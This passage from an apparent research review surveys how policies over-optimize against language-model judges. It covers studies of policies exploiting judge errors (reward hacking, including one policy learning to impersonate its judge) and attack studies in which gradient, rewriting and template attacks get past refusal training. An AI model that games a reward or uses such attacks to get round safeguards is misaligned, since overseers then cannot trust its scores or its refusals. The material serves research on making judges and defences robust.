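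Wang defined the capability gap as the log-odds of the judge's discrimination minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. In two comparisons, the judge with the larger gap was fooled sooner and its fooled fraction levelled off higher, which suggests that the gap is not what protects a judge. In the first, the 3B Qwen2.5 judge had a gap of 2.40 over the 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge had a gap of 1.49 over the 1.5B policy. The 3B judge's fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge, and its plateau was 0.40 higher. In the second, the 1.5B judge with the 0.5B policy had a larger gap than the 3B judge with the 1.5B policy, but its fooled fraction reached 0.5 in 19 steps instead of 37, and its plateau was 0.32 higher. Wang chose both comparisons before training any policy against the 3B judge.

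Four judges scored both policies. The 1.5B policy was closer to each judge in ability than the 0.5B policy was, so it should have fooled them more if the gap in ability mattered. Its plateau was slightly lower than the 0.5B policy's with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge and the Llama judge, and clearly lower with the 3B judge. It was slightly higher with the 7B judge, but that difference disappeared once Wang corrected for right answers that the scoring program had misread.

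Over all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between the plateau and the judge's discrimination was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation with the capability gap was −0.30, with an interval from −0.80 to 0.34. The difference between the two correlations has an interval from −0.95 to 0.00, so Wang states that the data can't formally separate the two explanations, either for the plateau or for how soon the policy fools the judge. With only two policies, the two measures are nearly the same variable, because the gap is the judge's log-odds minus one of two constants. The intervals are also too narrow, since the combinations share judges and policies.

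Discrimination also depends partly on the policy. Wang measured it on each policy's own answers, and all four shared judges discriminated less well among the stronger policy's answers. The 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge's discrimination, for example, fell from 0.740 to 0.677. A correlation with discrimination may therefore partly reflect the policy's ability.

Wang's experiment barely tests the case of most concern, a judge weaker than its policy. The only judge smaller than its policy was the 0.6B Qwen3 model, which was paired with the 1.5B policy. It solved 58.5% of the problems and the policy solved 61%, so their abilities were almost equal. Its plateau was 0.980, but the larger 1.5B judge had already plateaued at 0.965, which left almost no room for a worse result.

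None of the 12 combinations raised average held-out accuracy by more than four percentage points at any point in training. To test whether the judges' errors were the cause, Wang repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 1.5B policy then gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' errors explain its earlier lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so it may have been unable to learn much from this training with any reward. The judges still lowered its accuracy in several runs, to 9% or less with the two weakest judges.

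This is one preprint on one task, with policies no larger than 1.5B parameters and two to four runs per combination. Claude Opus 5.5 performed the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that the capability gap alone determines how fast overoptimization happens, but it provides little evidence about large models or judges that reason.

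### Judges and policies that grow together

Zhou tested more directly what happens when both models improve, by extending the self-judging experiment in mathematics from one Qwen3 model to four, each acting as both judge and policy. The policies again had to answer without written working. The figures are averages over three runs, measured after training on a smaller set of test problems than before.

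| Size of policy and judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 79% | 16% | 64 points |
| 4B | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| 8B | 95% | 33% | 62 points |
| 14B | 92% | 39% | 53 points |

The difference shrank a little at 14B, but mainly because the policy made fewer mistakes. The difference can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, and it reached 76% of that limit at 1.7B and 87% at 14B. Zhou also measured how often the original, untrained judge accepted wrong answers. Training raised that rate from 65% to 89% at 4B, from 44% to 93% at 8B and from 60% to 89% at 14B. By Wang's formula, these increases correspond to fooled fractions of roughly 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7, which show no sign of improving with size.

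This would be expected if the capability gap mattered, since a model cannot be more capable than itself. But a model that judges its own answers is also especially likely to share the misunderstandings behind them, so a separate judge of the same size might have done better. The results also varied by model family and from run to run. The effect was weaker in a Llama model that began as a strict judge of its own work. When Gemma-3-12B judged itself, three of five runs ended with inflated acceptance.

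Zhou's coding experiments show why the judge's ability at the task may matter more than its lead over the policy. A 1.7B policy wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge chose among them, and hidden tests checked whether the chosen program worked. The acceptance rate of the chosen programs exceeded their true success rate by 59 percentage points with the 1.7B model as judge and by 38 points with an 8B judge.

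Zhou then required the judge to commit to its own solution first, a rule that had worked well in mathematics. This cut the 8B judge's excess to 23 points, and a 14B judge did no better. The 1.7B judge's excess rose to 64 points because most of its own solutions were wrong. The rule helps only judges that can solve enough of the problems themselves, regardless of the policy's ability.

### Stronger policies under a fixed reward

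Wang cites *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) for the finding that more capable agents can exploit misspecified rewards more, with sudden shifts in behaviour as capability grows. Wang tested only two policy sizes, too few to rule out a shift of this kind.

More recent experiments with language models mostly suggest the opposite. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that scaling up the policy reduces hacking without eliminating it. The policies were Qwen3-VL models of 2B to 32B parameters, which take both images and text. In the main comparison the rewards were fixed scoring rules, so the finding provides no evidence about larger judges.

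Each policy received an image and a question and had to either answer or refuse. One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The gold judge was a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which classified responses as hacking or not and compared their quality with that of responses from before reinforcement learning.

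| Policy size | Hacking, reward for form only | Hacking, reward with answer keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Most of the improvement under the cruder reward came before 8B. At 32B, 54.9% of the responses were still worse than before reinforcement learning. The better reward raised average quality, but 26.4% of the responses still got worse. The gold judge belongs to the same model family as the policies, so it may have missed some of their errors.

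Yao and colleagues also tried an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 point for anything else. The effect of size depended on the training algorithm. Hacking fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B with DAPO, but stayed at 67 to 68% with RLOO, where the share of harmless requests that got a worse response rose from 79.5% to 86.1%.

In a study of medical questions, larger policies exploited a weak judge about as much as smaller ones did. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Qwen2.5 policies of 7B, 14B and 32B parameters trained against the same weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. The larger policies earned higher scores from a panel of reference judges. But among the rubric items that the weak judge newly credited, the share that didn't deserve credit rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

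### When ability replaces exploitation

A policy can raise its proxy score by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose a share p of its answers is correct, and the judge accepts all of these along with a share f of the wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate is p + (1 − p)f, so the most the policy could gain by making its wrong answers more convincing is

$$(1-p)(1-f).$$

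Zhou's 4B policy began with p at about 0.21 and f at about 0.65, so it could gain up to 28 percentage points in this way. With p at 0.84 and the same f, it could gain only 6. The same model reached 84% on a related set of problems when it could write out its working. After training, its acceptance rate exceeded its accuracy by only 9 points with working, compared with 74 points without.

A stronger policy should therefore rely less on the judge's errors when it can do the task and correct answers score highly. But correct answers don't score highly if the reward favours refusals whatever the question, as Yao and colleagues' cruder reward did. The policy then gains little from being able to answer well, which may be why the 32B model still got worse on most inputs.

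The outputs a policy favours before training also matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses how training can stall around a poor output that the judge scores as mediocre, if the policy initially writes that output more often than the best one. A stronger policy that already favours the best output is less likely to get stuck. But it may also write outputs that a weaker policy would almost never produce, and training can then reinforce those that the judge overrates. Wang's small policies fooled their judges with ordinary mistakes, while the much more capable policy of Kenton and colleagues learned to impersonate the judge. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this contrast to ability alone.

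A larger policy can reach a higher peak gold score but start to decline sooner. In the creative-writing experiments of *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, policies of four sizes trained against the same reasoning judge. The 8B policy reached the highest gold score but peaked first, around step 130. The 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the run. With an answer-only judge, larger policies simply got higher gold scores. The results come from a single run per policy, and the researchers caution that the curves don't identify a cause.

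Developers also tend to give stronger models harder work, and on harder work a model may again need to exploit a judge's errors to score well. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, found less reward hacking among more capable models, though it never fell to zero, and far more hacking on larger tasks. In the worst cases, its measure of hacking reached 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines.

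## Benchmark tests: whether accuracy measured in advance predicts resistance

Training a policy against every candidate judge would cost too much, so developers usually compare judges on fixed pairs of answers where they already know which is better. Larger judges generally do better on these tests. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained judges from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B to 14B parameters, and agreement with the correct labels rose steadily with size on four test sets. Experiments that trained policies against judges give mixed evidence on whether these scores predict resistance to overoptimization. In creative writing, reasoning judges did better on fixed pairs but worse when policies were trained against them. In mathematics, how well a judge initially told better answers from worse ones predicted fairly well how far policies later fooled it.

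### Pairs with a planted flaw

Some tests make the worse answer misleadingly attractive to better approximate the conditions of optimization. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built one such test from 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one. For 784 of the pairs, two lawyers prepared questions and sound answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. The other 419 pairs, on general instructions, come from an older benchmark.

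The gold-preference rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the sound answer higher. Ties count as failures, and guessing would give 50%. The table shows this rate for eight public reward models on 967 held-out pairs, with three of the five kinds of flaw listed separately.

| Reward model | Size | Fake authority | Flattery or missing caveats | Off-topic answer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
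| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 57% | 83% | 52% | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 90% | 63% | 52% | 70.0% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 55% | 65% | 89% | 74.2% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 78% | 82% | 81% | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 84% | 79% | 47% | 71.0% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8B | 81% | 74% | 54% | 71.8% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 72% | 86% | 92% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 84% | 83% | 67% | 79.9% |

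Larger models tend to score higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 between size and the overall rate. But the two 8B models differ by 12 points, which is more than the gap between the two InternLM2 models, even though one of those is eleven times as large as the other. The 20B model came third overall, behind a 3B and an 8B model. It beat each of those two on six of the 13 subcategories and lost on five, according to the paper's figures, although the paper says it did worse than them on most. The larger InternLM2 model was much better than the smaller one at rejecting responses with flattery or missing caveats, but somewhat worse at rejecting those with fake authority.

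Liu, Bo and colleagues could also repair much of the weakness without a larger model. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the features in its last layer, with a weight vector w. They took pairs that a model had got wrong, averaged the difference in features between the flawed and the sound answers, and did this for several kinds of flaw. If P is the projection onto the directions they found, the new weights are

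$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

where α sets the strength of the correction. This raised the gold-preference rate on the targeted flaws by an average of 21 points. The smallest model's rate on fake authority rose from 57% to 81%, close to the 84% of the unedited 20B model. The small model apparently had much of the information it needed and weighted it badly. The repair does require examples of each flaw, though, and a developer has none for flaws that a policy has yet to discover.

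### Bias sensitivity and judge size

Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested 12 biases, including preferences for longer answers, confident answers and answers that cite authorities. They started from pairs that people had labelled. For most of the biases, a language model rewrote both answers, adding the attractive feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. For others, the researchers changed the surroundings, for example by telling the judge that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is

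$$\frac{\text{verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts that were right before the change}}.$$

Leaving out the verdicts that were wrong from the start separates susceptibility to a bias from plain lack of ability.

Sensitivity fell noticeably from 0.5B to 14B parameters among generative judges, which write out their reasoning and verdict. Among discriminative judges, which are reward models, it stayed low and roughly flat as size increased, even though accuracy improved.

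The flat result is hard to interpret because all these judges had trained on pairs with the same biases planted in them. At 7B, that training data alone cut the reward model's sensitivity from 30% to 12% and the generative judge's from 21% to 11%, so sensitivity may already have been too low for size to reduce it much further. The experiment doesn't show how sensitivity changes with size in reward models with only ordinary training.

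Two public reward models from the same study, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, show that equally accurate models can differ widely in how much planted features mislead them. Both chose the better answer on 83% of the unaltered pairs, but one had a sensitivity of 11% and the other 23%. These rates understate the difference. In the first model, the planted features turned 288 right verdicts wrong and 243 wrong verdicts right, so most of its reversals look like inconsistency rather than bias. In the second, they turned 588 right verdicts wrong and 161 wrong verdicts right. Accuracy therefore fell by 1.5 percentage points in the first model and 14 in the second.

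### Why equal accuracy can give different results

Accuracy would be enough if a judge's errors were all independent, normally distributed noise on normally distributed quality, the pure regressional case. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derived the relation between accuracy and optimization for this case and solved it numerically, but it also has a simple closed form. A judge with accuracy a on random pairs achieves a fraction

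$$\sin\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

of the gain that a perfect judge would achieve, at every n. An accuracy of 60% gives 31% of the possible gain, 75% gives 71%, and 90% gives 95%. The more accurate judge is therefore always the better one to optimize against.

Two judges can be equally accurate even if one makes its errors mostly among the outputs it scores highest. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that one answer in a hundred is a fake with a quality of −3. A noisy judge ranks answers by their quality plus a small random error, so nearly all its mistakes are between answers of similar quality. An exploitable judge ranks the genuine answers perfectly but puts every fake at the top. It is wrong when a pair contains one fake and one genuine answer, which happens in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about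 2%, of random pairs. If the noisy judge's random error has a standard deviation of about 0.06, it is also wrong on about 2% of pairs, so both judges are about 98% accurate.

Under best-of-n, the exploitable judge picks a fake whenever at least one turns up among the n draws. If $m_n$ is the average quality of the best of n genuine answers, the quality of its choice averages

$$0.99^n m_n - 3(1 - 0.99^n).$$

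| Number of draws | Average quality, noisy judge | Average quality, exploitable judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.50 | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | 3.23 | −3.00 |

With the exploitable judge, quality peaks at about 11 draws and then collapses. A test on a thousand random pairs would show about 20 errors for each judge and give no reason to prefer either. The judges differ in which pairs they get wrong, and optimization raises the share of outputs on which the exploitable judge is wrong from 1% to nearly all.

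### Test accuracy and trained policies

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8B Llama model, each on data with a different share of its labels flipped. They used each reward model in turn as the gold judge and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold score from optimizing against the proxy by the gain from optimizing against the gold judge itself.

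A proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs, correlated with this outcome at 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.64 under reinforcement learning. In a straight-line fit, accuracy explains 57% and 41% of the variation in the outcome (the squares of the correlations). Proxies of similar accuracy could still behave quite differently. Gold scores hardly declined under optimization when the gold judge was the model trained on clean labels, but they declined for nearly every proxy when it was a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Random label flips are a milder test than human biases. All the reward models had 8B parameters, so the study provides no evidence about size.

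Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used people's votes as the outcome. A Llama 3.1 model with 8B parameters wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine public reward models scored these answers, and the researchers used each one's scores to train a separate copy of the Llama model with DPO. They then put the nine trained copies on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes, including votes on three unmodified models.

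Larger reward models did not consistently produce higher-rated policies. The 340B-parameter reward model produced the lowest-rated policy of the nine, at 1172. The model before training was rated 1178, but the difference is within the margin of error. Three developers had supplied reward models in two sizes. The 70B Athene model led to a rating of 1216 and the 8B version to 1209, also within the margin of error. Skywork's 27B and 8B models, which were built on different base models, led to ratings of 1173 and 1176. InternLM2's 20B model led to a rating of 1173, clearly below the 1204 of the 7B model, even though the 20B model had been more accurate on pairs with checkable answers, at 63% compared with 60%.

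The best predictor was accuracy on 16,038 pairs that Chatbot Arena users had voted on, with a correlation of 0.77, which accounts for 59% of the variation. Using each judge's results in its weakest categories raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any area where its judge is weak. A judge's accuracy in ranking whole language models had almost no predictive value. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, but Frick and colleagues had chosen the reward models from among RewardBench's high scorers, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation unreliable.

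These figures are rough. With nine reward models, a 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked the best measure after comparing many. The optimization was also fairly mild, since DPO used a fixed set of answers from the original policy. Frick and colleagues note that other measures may matter more for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a weaker connection under reinforcement learning. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. However, this comparison used the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so it measured peak performance on ordinary tasks and not the decline afterward.

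Some of the apparent link between accuracy and results may also come from model size. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, where one network is both policy and judge, accuracy on preference comparisons had little or no relation to win rate under DPO and SLiC. Under IPO the two were weakly related, but the relation disappeared among models of the same size, because larger models were better at both classifying answers and writing them.

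### Choosing the answers to test on

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model's accuracy depends on the pairs used to measure it. In training, the model scores the current policy's outputs on the training prompts, so its accuracy on a public benchmark may be misleading if those outputs and prompts are very different from the benchmark's. Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy on the policy's own answers predicts better, using answers from before optimization, and found no consistent improvement. The rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 under reinforcement learning. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because a policy's early answers may look little like those it writes later.

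The quality of the answers mattered more than which model had written them. The most useful tests paired very good answers with middling ones for reinforcement learning, and middling answers with poor ones for best-of-n, which optimizes less strongly. A test is apparently more informative when its answers are about as good as the ones optimization will produce.

Accuracy also measures only which answer scored higher, not by how much. The size of the gap makes no difference under best-of-n, but it can matter in reinforcement learning. Suppose one judge scores a good answer 1 point above a bad one and another scores it 0.1 above, so both are equally accurate on this pair. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the good answer over the bad one by about 22,000 under the first judge and by 2.7 under the second. The same holds for mistakes, so a few errors with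 large score gaps can do far more damage than many with small gaps.

Correlation with reference scores can also overstate how well a judge picks the best answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the answer it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

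Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got good answers from every model and others got poor ones, and both sets of scores reflected this. That raises the overall correlation but doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied.

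When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain captured rose from 21% to 61%. The test used 7,000 pairs, including 500 easy ones that inflate the results, and the advantage was less consistent with four candidates. Choosing among four answers applies only about 0.6 nats of optimization pressure, so these results show how much a judge helps early on, well before overoptimization would normally appear. Even at that stage, changing how the judge was asked for its verdict made a large difference without changing its size.

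### Tests with several wrong answers

The most promising tests compare a good answer with many bad ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where the gold score could simply be whether the answer was correct. They fitted the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues to the gold and proxy results up to n = 1,024, or 5.9 nats. If f(x) is the gold curve, g(x) the proxy curve and x the square root of the KL divergence, their degree of overoptimization is

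$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where k is the end of the tested range. It is 0 if the curves coincide, and it can be large even if quality never falls. It did, however, explain more than 70% of the variation in how well policies performed after reinforcement learning.

Measuring γ requires scoring more than 500,000 answers for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would predict it with less computation. They compared 16 designs, five of which appear below. In designs with several wrong answers, a reward model passes only if it scores the correct answer above all of them. The last two columns give the share of the variation in γ that each test explained for two policies.

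| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Mistral policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without preference training | 3% | 1% |
| One, rewritten step by step by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% | 60% |
| One, rewritten step by step by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 21% | 7% |
| One, rewritten step by step by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 94% | 80% |
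| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 94% | 84% |

RewardBench uses the design in the top row for mathematics. It predicted almost nothing, probably because the two kinds of answer look so different. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, while the unaligned GPT-4 tended to write at length, so a reward model could score well by preferring short answers. Removing that difference produced most of the improvement. Adding wrong answers from many models helped further, but restyling a single wrong answer did not. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* likewise found that comparing one correct solution with many wrong ones predicted results after optimization well, while RewardBench predicted them only weakly.

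The example of the exploitable judge suggests why testing with several wrong answers helps. If one wrong answer in a hundred fools a judge, it fails on 1% of pairs, which contain one wrong answer each, and on almost 9% of sets with nine wrong answers. The advantage may be smaller outside mathematics. When Wen and colleagues used five answers per prompt instead of two on RewardBench's mixed prompts, the rank correlation rose only from about 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 for the better measures.

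Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a test purely because it predicts γ. One test design explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in results after reinforcement learning. Another design explained more than 83% of the variation in those results.

A fixed test can also miss errors that are rare among the answers it contains. Suppose one wrong answer in 10,000 fools a judge completely. A test with 500 problems and nine wrong answers to each has a 64% chance of including none of these. If they are equally rare among a policy's outputs, best-of-n with a thousand draws would still choose one on about 10% of prompts.

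## Attack studies: how robustness changes with model size and compute

An attack is a search for inputs that one particular model gets wrong, and unlike a fixed test, it can continue until it finds some. A policy in training also finds outputs that its judge overrates, but it finds good answers along the way. An attacker is the limiting case of such a policy because it aims only to cause errors. Attack studies therefore come closest to testing resistance in its most demanding sense.

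An attacker's task is in some ways easier than a policy's. An attacker may use meaningless strings of characters, whereas a policy starts from ordinary language and usually stays fairly close to it. Some attackers can see the parameters of the model they attack and calculate which changes to the text would cause the largest errors, while a policy learns only from scores. An attacker can also tailor its text to a single input, but a policy must learn behavior that works on many prompts.

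In other ways the policy has the advantage over an attacker, because it writes the whole output and gets far more attempts. An attacker typically makes fewer than about a thousand attempts on an input, while reasoning judges scored more than a million answers in the longest training runs against them. The policies that deceived gpt-oss-120b in those runs had no access to its parameters.

### Models without special defences

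In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked Pythia models with 7.6M to 11.6B parameters, all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, and newer Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B to 14B. They fine-tuned these models as classifiers for up to six tasks: recognizing spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, checking whether two passwords match, finding the longer of two words, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, and choosing the more harmless of two conversations. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models wrote free text and had to refuse harmful requests.

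The attacker adds a short string to the input. One attack tries random strings, another uses the model's gradients, and a third needs only the model's outputs. The attack success rate is the share of the model's initially correct answers that the attacker can make wrong.

The helpfulness and harmlessness tasks are the closest to a judge's work, because Howe and colleagues built them from a public dataset of preference comparisons. The attacker's text comes after both conversations, so it doesn't change which conversation is better. A policy can write only its own answer, so it couldn't add text there. Even without an attack, no model reached 75% accuracy on either task. On helpfulness, the smallest and largest Pythia models both scored about 61%.

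The preference tasks also seem to have been easy to attack. Howe and colleagues set the attack strength for each task so that success rates would not all end up near 0 or 100%. Their gradient-based attack ran for ten steps on spam, film reviews and passwords, but only two on the preference tasks and word length. A plausible reason is that a judge with 61% accuracy gives many pairs probabilities near 50%. If the judge gives the right answer a probability of 55%, an attacker has to shift the log-odds by only 0.2 to change the verdict, compared with 4.6 at a probability of 99%.

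Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a 6.7B-parameter model was easier to attack than a 124M-parameter one, and on word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust when judging harmlessness, but not clearly so when judging helpfulness. When the Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests, robustness rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because those models had gone through safety training.

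Attack compute had a much more regular effect. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute that the attacker spends, the results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b,$$

where a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by $10^a$. Suppose a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. With ten times the compute it succeeds 3% of the time, with a hundred times 9%, and with ten thousand times 50%. The formula has no level of robustness at which further compute stops helping the attacker. Larger models often had a smaller a, including the Pythia models on both preference tasks, so extra compute gained an attacker less against them. There were exceptions, such as the attack without gradients on spam.

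Attacking a larger model takes more compute partly because each attempt requires running a larger model. This helps protect a chatbot against outsiders, but not a judge in a training run, because the developer supplies the compute to run the judge. A judge's protection depends on how many attempts it takes to fool it. Larger Pythia models consistently required more attempts, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes required similar numbers. Howe and colleagues suspect that differences in robustness were smaller among the Qwen2.5 models partly because larger models had generated much of their pretraining data.

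### Adversarial training

Developers rarely deploy a model without some defence, and a common one is adversarial training, in which they attack the model and then train it further on the attacked inputs with their correct labels. Howe and colleagues did this in rounds, each time adding 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and then training the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved.

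Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each example takes more compute to attack and train on. Robustness improved at about the same pace at every size, so a larger model that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

A developer can't train on attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks they hadn't been trained on. Models trained against the gradient-based attack also resisted the weaker attack without gradients, and size made little difference. Training on random strings, a weak attack, helped small models resist the gradient-based attack more than it helped large ones. That attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%.

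Larger models seem to generalize a defence further than smaller ones, but only to attacks fairly close to the ones in training. After training on adversarial strings at the end of the input, larger models kept most of their robustness to strings slightly before the end, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put the string at the start, robustness did not carry over reliably at any size.

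This limit could be serious for a judge. A developer might collect outputs that fooled the judge and train the judge on them. The next policy would then earn high scores by exploiting whatever weaknesses remained, which need not resemble the old ones.

### Whether attack or defence gains more from compute

Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides on a single plot. Its horizontal axis shows how much compute the defender has spent on adversarial training, D. Its vertical axis shows how much compute the attacker needs per input to succeed 2% of the time, A. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own line. A line with slope s means that

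$$A \propto D^s.$$

At a slope of 1, the attack success rate would stay the same if attacker and defender both doubled their compute. Every slope in the plot is below 1. At a slope of 0.5, doubling the compute spent on adversarial training increases the compute an attacker needs for the same success rate by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubles its compute succeeds more often than before.

Larger models could reverse this, because their lines lie in a better position for the defender. A simple formula with invented exponents shows how. Let N be the size of the model and suppose that

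$$A = c\,N^p D^s.$$

If the defender multiplies both N and D by k, the compute the attacker needs rises by a factor of $k^{p+s}$. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.7, doubling both raises it by a factor of about 2.3, so the defender gains an advantage even though it would fall behind at any fixed size. Howe and colleagues suggest this could happen if the trend continues, but the attacker had the advantage at every size in the range they studied.

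The extrapolation is long, since the main plot covers Pythia models of up to 11.6B parameters on spam detection, a much easier task than comparing answers. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attacker switched to a new attack or placed the attack text in a different position. Stronger attacks may also appear, but so may more efficient ways to find examples for adversarial training, which Howe and colleagues say could help the defender.

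The horizontal axis also leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model. In one of the comparisons, adversarial training took only a hundred-thousandth as much compute as pretraining. The omission matters if a developer would pretrain the larger model for the sake of robustness, but not if the developer already has it.

In ordinary training, the developer supplies both the judge and the optimization pressure. If the comparison between attacker and defender carries over, a judge that improves only through adversarial training would fall behind when optimization pressure grows at the same rate as that training. It may not carry over, because Howe and colleagues attacked each input separately and did not train policies.

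### Cheap attacks and expensive ones

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured robustness by the computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests, because an average success rate can hide large differences in how much effort an attack takes. Computation was counted in floating-point operations (single additions and multiplications), and the attacker had up to ten steps per request. One attack used gradients, one had a second language model rewrite the request after each failure, and one applied ready-made templates.

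The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The first three numeric columns give the computation needed for 50% success, in trillions of operations.

| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Success within ten steps, 0.5B → 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 20 | 174 | 400 | 99% → 73% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 16 | 34 | 39 | 99% → 97% |
| Templates | 8 | 13 | 23 | 99% → 94% |

From 0.5B to 7B parameters, the compute needed for the gradient-based attack rose twentyfold, while that for the template attack rose less than threefold. Even the twentyfold rise overstates the gain in robustness, because the 7B model is about 14 times as large as the smallest, and most of the compute in a gradient-based attack on a large model goes to running the model. Much of the increase would therefore appear even if the attack took no more steps. The success rate within ten steps is a better measure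 of a judge's robustness, and it barely changed for the two attacks that need less compute.

Training after pretraining affected robustness more than model size did. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an 8B model, Tulu 3, at successive stages of this training. The template attack succeeded 50% of the time after training on written examples, 67% after further training on preference comparisons, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Safety training had mixed effects. A 4B Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning to be safe resisted rewritten requests better than the ordinary version, but the gradient-based attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute the rise to safety training on natural language, which did not prepare the model for the strange strings that gradient-based attacks find.

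Strings optimized against the 0.5B model also worked on an 8B Qwen3 model about 15% of the time, and more compute barely raised that rate. Models of different sizes therefore share some weaknesses, at least across two generations from the same developer. A larger judge may likewise have errors that a policy learned to exploit in a smaller one.

These experiments measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and none of the models had more than 8B parameters. The attacks were also not tailored to each model's defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 recent defences. For most of those defences, the originally reported success rates were near zero.

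### Image classifiers and Go programs

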